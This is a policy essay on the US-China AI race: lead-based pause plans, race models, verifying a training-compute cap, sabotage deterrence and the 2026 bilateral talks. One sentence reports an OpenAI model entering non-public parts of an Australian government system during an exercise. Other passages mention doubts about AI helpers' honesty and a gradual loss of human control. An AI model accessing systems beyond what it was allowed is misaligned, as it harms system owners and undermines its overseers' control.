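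They have strong reasons to argue that way. According to Quartz, the thesis of Amodei's 2026 essay is that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, because the prize is so large. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to keep improving their models past the point where they should stop, and to hand over control gradually without ever deciding to.

Pausing is useless if a rival can steal the paused model, because the theft would erase the whole lead at once. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long investigation that drew on more than 100 interviews, found "severe vulnerabilities" in the security of leading AI developers. Aschenbrenner considered it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and thought their secret methods might soon be worth as much as a cluster ten times larger. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a rival that stole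 a tenfold advantage would gain about 11 months, more than this year's estimates of the entire gap.

If poor security lets China advance mainly by copying American work, China would slow down when America does, and a pause would give up little of America's lead. Greenblatt and Larsen call one strategy based on this "China match", in which American companies go only as fast as China would by itself. It would fail if Chinese developers could keep advancing without American help, and they have capable researchers and millions of chips of their own.

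*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the effort put into safety during a pause, including how much AI helps, matters more than the pause's length. If a company puts a tenth of its researchers on safety for a year, they do the equivalent of 1.2 months of work by the whole staff. If everyone works on safety for four months, with AI that triples their output, they do 12 months of work. This is the main argument for saving the lead until AI can speed up safety work this way. However, the AI systems helping with this work are the ones whose honesty is in doubt. Situational Awareness' *Superalignment* also warns that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research, because it has fewer reliable measures of success.

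Finally, the company has to start again. Under Plan C, it hands the management of AI research to systems it has come to trust, and it keeps some of its lead for that stage because safe systems may be slower. In *AI 2027*, the safer model speeds up research 20-fold, while Agent-4 had reached 70-fold. If the leader restarts two months ahead but moves at 80% of its rival's pace, the rival catches up after ten months. Before then, the leader must deal with the rival in some other way. It could share its safety methods, but a racing rival would adopt them only if they barely slowed it down. Otherwise, the leader would have to sabotage the rival's project or get governments to impose the methods.

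### Leads of 3, 7 and 18 months

Some of the lead is therefore unavailable for safety work. The usable pause is

*P* = *L* − *u* − *r*,

where *L* is the lead, *u* is the time lost between the first warning and the decision to stop, and *r* is the lead kept for the restart. In *AI 2027* the warning comes in September and the vote in October, so one month is a fair guess for *u*. For *r*, two months is a sensible minimum. On the default path in *AI 2040*, AI goes from outperforming the top human experts to superintelligence in two months, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. A leader that restarts two months ahead would complete that stretch before its rival began it.

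| Lead | Usable pause | Enough for Aschenbrenner's six-month delay? | Enough for the one-year minimum of Greenblatt's Plan B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | No | No |
| 7 months | 4 months | No | No |
| 18 months | 15 months | Yes | Yes |

Epoch AI has measured an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023. Even without any deductions, that lead would exceed Aschenbrenner's delay by only a month. None of the leads comes near the ten years in *AI 2040*. Larsen told Axios that the transition should take "many years, maybe a decade or so".

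A leader could make its lead last longer by slowing down instead of stopping. At half speed it loses half a month of lead every month, so the four usable months in the middle row become eight. But its models keep getting more capable during those months, and the safety team has to keep up with them.

Chip controls are unlikely to produce the 18-month lead shown in the table. By the lag formula, if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, an 18-month lead requires about 40 times as much compute as the rival has. A two-year lead, like the one Aschenbrenner hoped for, requires 144 times as much. Even if effective compute grew only 7.5-fold a year, an 18-month lead would require about 20 times as much. Current estimates of the American compute advantage over China range from five to ten times. An intelligence explosion might widen the lead, and it would bring far more progress in each month, but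 it would give people no more time to check the results.

### A country's lead and a company's lead

These calculations all assume that the leading country can act as one developer. Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B, which is also American, and seven months ahead of China. A finds a serious problem and stops alone for three months. B passes it after one month and reaches the same dangerous stage. A's pause has delayed the danger by one month, and A ends it two months behind B. The United States still leads China by six months, but nobody has used that remaining lead for safety.

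If A and B both stop for three months, each gets three months for safety work and the national lead falls to four. American companies can use the national lead this way only if every one of them that is ahead of China joins the pause. If one refuses, the others can pause without falling behind it only for as long as their lead over it, which in the past year has sometimes been a few weeks.

Some lead-based plans therefore include a way to make American companies act together. In *AI 2027*, the president shuts down the other projects. Amodei's 2026 essay proposes that a common legal framework of regulation and industry standards govern competition among companies in democracies, a milder method that depends on Congress or several governments. In Greenblatt's Plan B, the US government coordinates the companies.

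Plan C has no such mechanism, so its assumed lead can be as short as one month. Greenblatt and Larsen consider "self immolation", in which a responsible company stops anyway, lets its rivals pass and offers them the results of its safety research. They think this might turn out to have been the morally right choice, but that chief executives would almost certainly refuse. Stopping would also show governments that an informed company was frightened enough to give up its position.

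### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models the incentive to cut safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first, so choosing more safety always slows a team down. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI is safe. An unsafe AI causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, for enmity, is 0 if the teams do not care who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

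Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. In equilibrium, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*,

or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. The reason is easiest to see with *e* = 1 and Δ = 0.2. If the leader chose *s* = 0.5, the rival could overtake it by choosing 0.25, and would do so, because it has nothing to lose. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.2, where the rival cannot win even with no safety at all. The AI then causes a disaster 80% of the time, although the leader is ahead and both teams know the risk.

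The model does not express leads in months, but a lead of *L* months corresponds to Δ = *L*/*K*, where *K* is the number of months the necessary safety work would take. The table gives the probability of disaster.

| Lead | 6 months of safety work, *e* = 1 | 24 months of safety work, *e* = 1 | 24 months of safety work, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 88% | 75% |
| 7 months | 0% | 71% | 42% |
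| 18 months | 0% | 25% | 0% |

These risks are too high to take literally, because in the model, a team that does no safety work always causes a disaster. The pattern in how the risk changes is more useful. Each extra month of lead reduces the risk by the same amount until the lead is long enough for full safety, and after that a longer lead doesn't reduce it further. Halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. A government that lengthens its lead in ways that make its rival more hostile may therefore gain less safety than it expects.

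In the model, knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. If each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and *e* = 1, the average risk is 50% when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, but 67% when everyone knows every team's. Teams that learn they are nearly level give up almost all safety, which outweighs the extra care taken by teams that learn they are far ahead. Measuring the gap better helps a leader plan a pause, but it can also make a close race riskier. Adding a third team when nobody knows any team's capability also raises the risk to 67%.

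*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, replaces the single choice with a longer race. Two teams start together and need the same number of steps to win a prize. A careless team moves *m* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything. Over time, teams copy whichever behaviour does better.

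When the prize is close and carelessness makes a team *m* times as fast, two careful teams do better than two careless ones if the risk from carelessness, *p*, is above 1 − 1/*m*. But care spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*m*). If *m* is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, carelessness spreads even though both teams would be better off if both were careful. When the prize is far away, the incentives change, and the study finds cases in which society gains from more risk-taking. It concludes that regulators need to know how long a race will last.

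The teams in that study start level, but its assumptions also imply how long a lead a careful team needs. A careful leader with *W* months of work left beats a careless rival if its lead is longer than (*m* − 1) × *W* months. With *m* = 1.5, a three-month lead is enough only when less than six months of work remain, a seven-month lead when less than 14 months remain, and an 18-month lead when less than three years remain. A given lead protects a careful leader better near the finish, which is another argument for not using it up early.

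Both models make the strong assumptions that there is a single prize and that safety work only slows a company down. Real companies sell products, and customers may pay more for reliable ones. The models also leave out copying, so a leader's discoveries never help its rival. Their most plausible lesson is that a leader that fears losing will not use its lead for safety when that lead is short compared with the time safety requires.

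### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Many politicians draw the opposite lesson from a close race and want fewer safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He does not dispute that countries are racing, but he argues that deregulation fails in three ways to deliver what its supporters promise.

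Abiri disputes three promised benefits of deregulation. The first is a durable lead. Abiri replies that AI abilities spread too fast, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Abiri considers it a bad trade to give up lasting safeguards for a few months' advantage. The second is faster innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty about liability, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and its Chinese competitor BYD. The third is security. Abiri thinks deregulation spreads tools for disinformation now and for biological weapons later, and finally leads each country to deploy systems it cannot control.

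The percentages are the weakest part of the argument, because a percentage difference in scores is a poor measure of a lead. But a lag of several months is still short, so Abiri's first objection holds even when the lead is measured in time.

A stronger reply from supporters of a lead is that it does not have to last for decades if it exists when it matters. If AI automates its own improvement, a lead of a few months might become permanent, which is Amodei's argument for chip controls. Abiri's evidence about past diffusion cannot rule this out, since nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion. But the same uncertainty makes it risky to abandon safeguards in advance, because a country would then have less oversight during the most dangerous period.

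The deregulation Abiri criticizes also differs from the lead-based safety plans. Deregulators accept less safety to move faster, whereas Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt want to slow down to make AI safer. But the first approach can undermine the second, because a country told for years that any delay helps China will find it hard to accept one. In *AI 2027*, the executives who oppose slowing down argue that it would help China, pointing out that their rival is only two months behind.

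The effect of ordinary safety rules on the American lead is also easy to exaggerate. If testing and disclosure requirements slowed American developers by 5% for two years, they would lose a little over a month of their lead. That would matter to a company a few weeks ahead of its nearest rival, although a rule that slowed all American companies equally would not change their order. The national lead would shrink by much less than the difference between the lowest and highest estimates of how far behind China is.

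## Safety plans that do not need a lead

A safety plan could instead assume that the United States and China will reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time. Stopping alone would then be too risky for either country. They could agree to stop together, or each could threaten to sabotage the other's most advanced projects. Both could also prepare for a world in which many people have the same models.

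### A shared limit on training

If both governments agreed to cap training at 10²⁷ operations per model, neither would rely on the other's word, so inspectors would have to count each country's AI chips, locate them and check how much chip time went into any one model.

The chip count matters because it caps how much training a cheating government could hide. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed performs about 10²² operations a year, so 100,000 hidden H100s could break the limit in about a year. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use the equivalent of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100s. If inspectors accepted a declaration of 1.8 million and the true figure was 2.8 million, the undeclared million could break the limit in about five weeks.

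A fixed limit on training computation would also become less strict as training methods improved. If better methods made training three times as efficient every year, a model trained at the limit in 2029 would be as capable as one trained with nine times as much computation in 2027. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly and agree on how fast software was improving. Epoch AI puts the rate anywhere between twofold and 50-fold a year.

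Developers could also get around the limit while appearing to comply. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a developer could secretly train a strong model above the limit and use its answers to train a second model below the limit. A developer could also split a run into pieces. Ansari cites a calculation that 58 small runs could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a large open model from 2022.

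### What inspectors could check

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 proposed ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and rated how close each is to working. The table lists some that a training limit would need.

| Question | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a hidden data centre? | Power records and infrared images | Available now |
| How many chips does a site hold? | Inspection on the spot | Available now |
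| Where is a particular chip? | Timed replies to a trusted server | Near-term |
| How many operations has a chip performed? | A meter inside the chip | Needs research and development |
| How did a developer train this model? | Repeating parts of the training | Needs research and development |
| Have both governments approved this run? | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative |

Current methods reveal little about what the chips are computing. A power meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads by their power and network use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers trying to disguise their work.

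An H100 can already use its secret key to sign a report that it is running approved firmware. In principle, a similar report could certify that the chip ran a particular program. But in April, when Ansari's review appeared, this feature did not work across many chips at once, and a large training run uses thousands. The H100 also counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, so they have little protection against an owner who wants to falsify them.

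A meter designed to resist tampering by the chip's owner would work like a prepaid electricity meter. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working until a regulator sends a signed renewal. The circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, though Ansari suspects this leaves too little room for defences against physical attack.

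To check a training run, inspectors would need copies of the model saved at intervals and a record of the data used in between. They would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals on a cluster that both sides trusted, and compare the results with the saved copies. This could confirm how the developer trained a declared model. To rule out undeclared models, inspectors would also need tamper-resistant logs from a sample of chips.

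Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments delay it. An agreement in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, power records and location checks.

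The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines similar methods to track nuclear material, and governments have tolerated its inspections. But radiation helps border officials detect nuclear material, while AI chips look much like other electronics. The IAEA system also took decades to build.

### Chips that nobody declares

Smuggled chips weaken a treaty more than they weaken an embargo. Large-scale smuggling may shorten the delay caused by an embargo by only a few months, but the same chips might be enough to train the one model that a treaty was meant to prevent.

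China's smuggled chips, about 450,000 H100 equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimate, could together perform 10²⁷ operations in about 11 weeks. Using them together is harder because they have many owners, but this matters less as methods for training over slow connections improve. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. It is unclear whether such methods can produce a leading model.

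Chinese-made chips present a different problem. Inspectors could watch the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, but they would also have to know the yield, or the share of chips that work. A factory that declared a yield of 36% when the true figure was 40% could hide a tenth of its output. A tenth of Huawei's estimated production in 2026 would be equivalent to 88,000 H100s, and hiding chips at that rate could break the limit in a little over a year.

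Inspectors might not trust a meter inside a Huawei chip either. Ansari argues that even a government could not afford to tamper with thousands of chips one by one, so the greater danger is a back door added during design or manufacture. China could raise the same objection to Nvidia's chips, and its officials raised security concerns about the H20. A partial remedy is to build the meter from published designs that both sides can examine, and cut open a random sample of chips to check that the factory followed them.

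By ChinaTalk's figures, about three-quarters of the compute physically inside China is smuggled or domestically made. An embargo that shrinks the total may raise that share, which would make the remaining chips harder to count.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a strategy that does not require a treaty. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain permanent dominance. It might start by spoiling a training run, then attack the power supply or cooling of data centres, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government expects this, none should try to race ahead. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear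 doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to each provocation, and to build data centres far from cities.

Deterrence of this kind could work between rivals who are level and do not trust each other. But it depends on much more reliable threats than nuclear deterrence does. Suppose success is worth *V* to a government, failure costs it *C*, and the rival has a probability *d* of noticing the attempt in time and stopping it. The threat deters only if

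*d* > *V* / (*V* + *C*).

In a nuclear war, *C* is the loss of a country's cities, so even a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack. If *C* is only a wrecked data centre and *V* is ten times as large, *d* has to exceed 91%.

Sabotage would seldom be that reliable. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but not a discovery that lets researchers do more with the same chips. During an intelligence explosion, the decisive progress might take only weeks. A developer can also resume a sabotaged training run from its last saved copy. Bombing the data centre would cause a longer delay, unless the developer had copies elsewhere and other chips to run them on.

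False alarms are also likely. Suppose one large training run in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and spies flag 90% of those but also 10% of ordinary runs. About five out of six flagged runs would be ordinary, and an attacker who acted on each warning would mostly destroy commercial projects.

Escalation is the other main objection. Threatening targets beyond the data centre raises *C* and strengthens deterrence, but carrying out the threat could start a war. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for reporting an AI incident, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack (summarised in EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an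 internal exercise. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's system, Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had lost control of its model or was acting for the US government.

The threat of sabotage could still make a treaty more attractive. A government that fears an attack on its data centres has a reason to let inspectors confirm that the centres are harmless.

### Chip controls as a bargaining counter

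Washington could offer Beijing chips in return for limits on AI training. After President Trump's visit to China in May, CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing hoped to forestall new export controls and tariffs. In September the two governments discussed AI within their trade consultations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington could deliver the chips in quarterly instalments and stop if China barred inspectors. The chips could also carry location checks or meters, which would make them easier to monitor than the Chinese chips they replaced.

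Beijing may not make large concessions for H200-class chips, since it left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Washington's leverage will also shrink as Chinese factories improve. The AI Overwatch Act's proposed ban on Blackwell sales might preserve America's advantage while removing the best thing Washington could trade for a safety agreement.

The controls also give China a reason to hide information that a treaty would require. A complete list of China's chips would show American investigators which ones were smuggled and perhaps who had sold them. Beijing would be unlikely to hand it over while Washington was prosecuting the sellers. An agreement might therefore have to include an amnesty for chips already in China, which would reward the smugglers but give inspectors an initial count to work from.

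The 2026 summits offer some evidence on whether controls drive Beijing away. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the détente, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. The controls did not stop the meeting, where Xi called for cooperation on AI safety. It is hard to say whether they helped bring it about, since Xi may want cooperation for other reasons.

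### What the 2026 talks produced

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments published texts promising a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

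Much of what American officials said later has no counterpart in the Chinese accounts.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written | Written |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written | Written |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | Written | The Chinese text uses "AI" |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's prepared speech, as an expectation | Not in the public summary |
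| Joint safety measures | Trump, in speech | Not in the account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| People involved in all military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television | Not in the account of the Shenzhen meeting |

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's speech of 10 November, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his television interview ten days later. RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reported Trump's claim about safety measures. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under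 human control.

The omissions do not prove that the Americans invented anything, since leaders often discuss more than they publish. But the same thing happened after the May summit, when the White House claimed agreement on Iranian and North Korean nuclear weapons that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military AI arrangement would work.

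Even the written commitments are vague and limited. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes adds that neither government has said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. Neither text limits training or allows inspections. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

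A modest start could still lead to larger agreements. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Some people compare the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The first treaty limits on their missiles followed nine years later, and a similar delay would be too long for the timetable in *AI 2040*.

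### Preparing for capabilities to spread

A treaty between governments also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Ansari notes that developers cannot recall or patch such a model either, and that adapting one usually takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, including people no government could plan a pause against.

Defenders can prepare during the months before an ability becomes public. Suppose a closed American model finds a set of software flaws, and an open-weight model able to find them appears *L* months later. If organisations fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share still open when attackers get the model is

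2^(−*L*/*h*).

After a five-month lag, 3% of the flaws remain if organisations halve the number every month, but nearly a third remain if halving takes three months. Faster repairs would therefore help about as much as a longer lead, but they work only if defenders can use the best models first. In June, an American order cut off foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models, including allied companies that might have used them to find flaws in their own systems.

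Other defences do not depend on which model an attacker has. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon may need to order DNA, and suppliers can check orders against known dangerous sequences. Abiri lists this screening among the safeguards that deregulation would weaken, along with model risk tests and liability rules. Screening fails if one supplier skips it, but suppliers of physical goods are easier to find and regulate than people who download files.

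Developers could also follow common standards before publishing a model's parameters. They could test what outsiders could do with it after cheap further training, warn the makers of vulnerable software several weeks in advance, and leave dangerous material out of the training data. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about five months behind in hacking even after Moonshot had deliberately weakened it, and removing dangerous material also makes a model less useful to defenders.

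A standard for open-weight models would be easier to verify than a limit on training, because anyone can download the models and test them. But it would have to cover every developer that publishes strong models, because a single developer that ignored it could give attackers what the others had withheld. Bessent expected the two governments to discuss testing methods, so such a standard may be one of the more realistic goals for their dialogue.

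### Whether near-parity helps

People who think equal rivals are more likely to reach an agreement often cite the nuclear arms talks. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when no other country had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused terms that would have let the Americans keep their weapons until the controls were in place. The two countries agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. But parity was not essential to an agreement, since they had signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads.

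The 1972 agreement also shows how trying to keep a lead can weaken a treaty. The United States had begun to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target, and did not want to give up its advantage. The agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union deployed similar missiles within about five years, and both arsenals grew. An AI treaty that limited the number of data centres but not what happened inside them could fail in the same way.

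Nuclear parity was fairly stable because a small advantage in warheads would not have let either side escape retaliation, but a small advantage in AI might be decisive if AI can speed up its own development. The models of AI races described earlier also suggest that rivals cut back on safety more when they are close.

Near-parity probably makes an agreement between rivals easier to sign and harder to keep. A follower 18 months behind would be reluctant to lock in its disadvantage, while a limit on two equal rivals would restrict both equally. But a follower only three months behind could take the lead if it can run a secret project for four months before inspectors notice. A follower 18 months behind could not, so inspectors have to detect violations faster as the gap narrows.

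The United States and China have models of similar quality, but the United States has far more chips. A limit on training alone would still let the United States run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model, which Beijing might find unacceptable. A limit on total compute would remove that advantage, and Washington would have little reason to agree to it while it believed the export controls were working.
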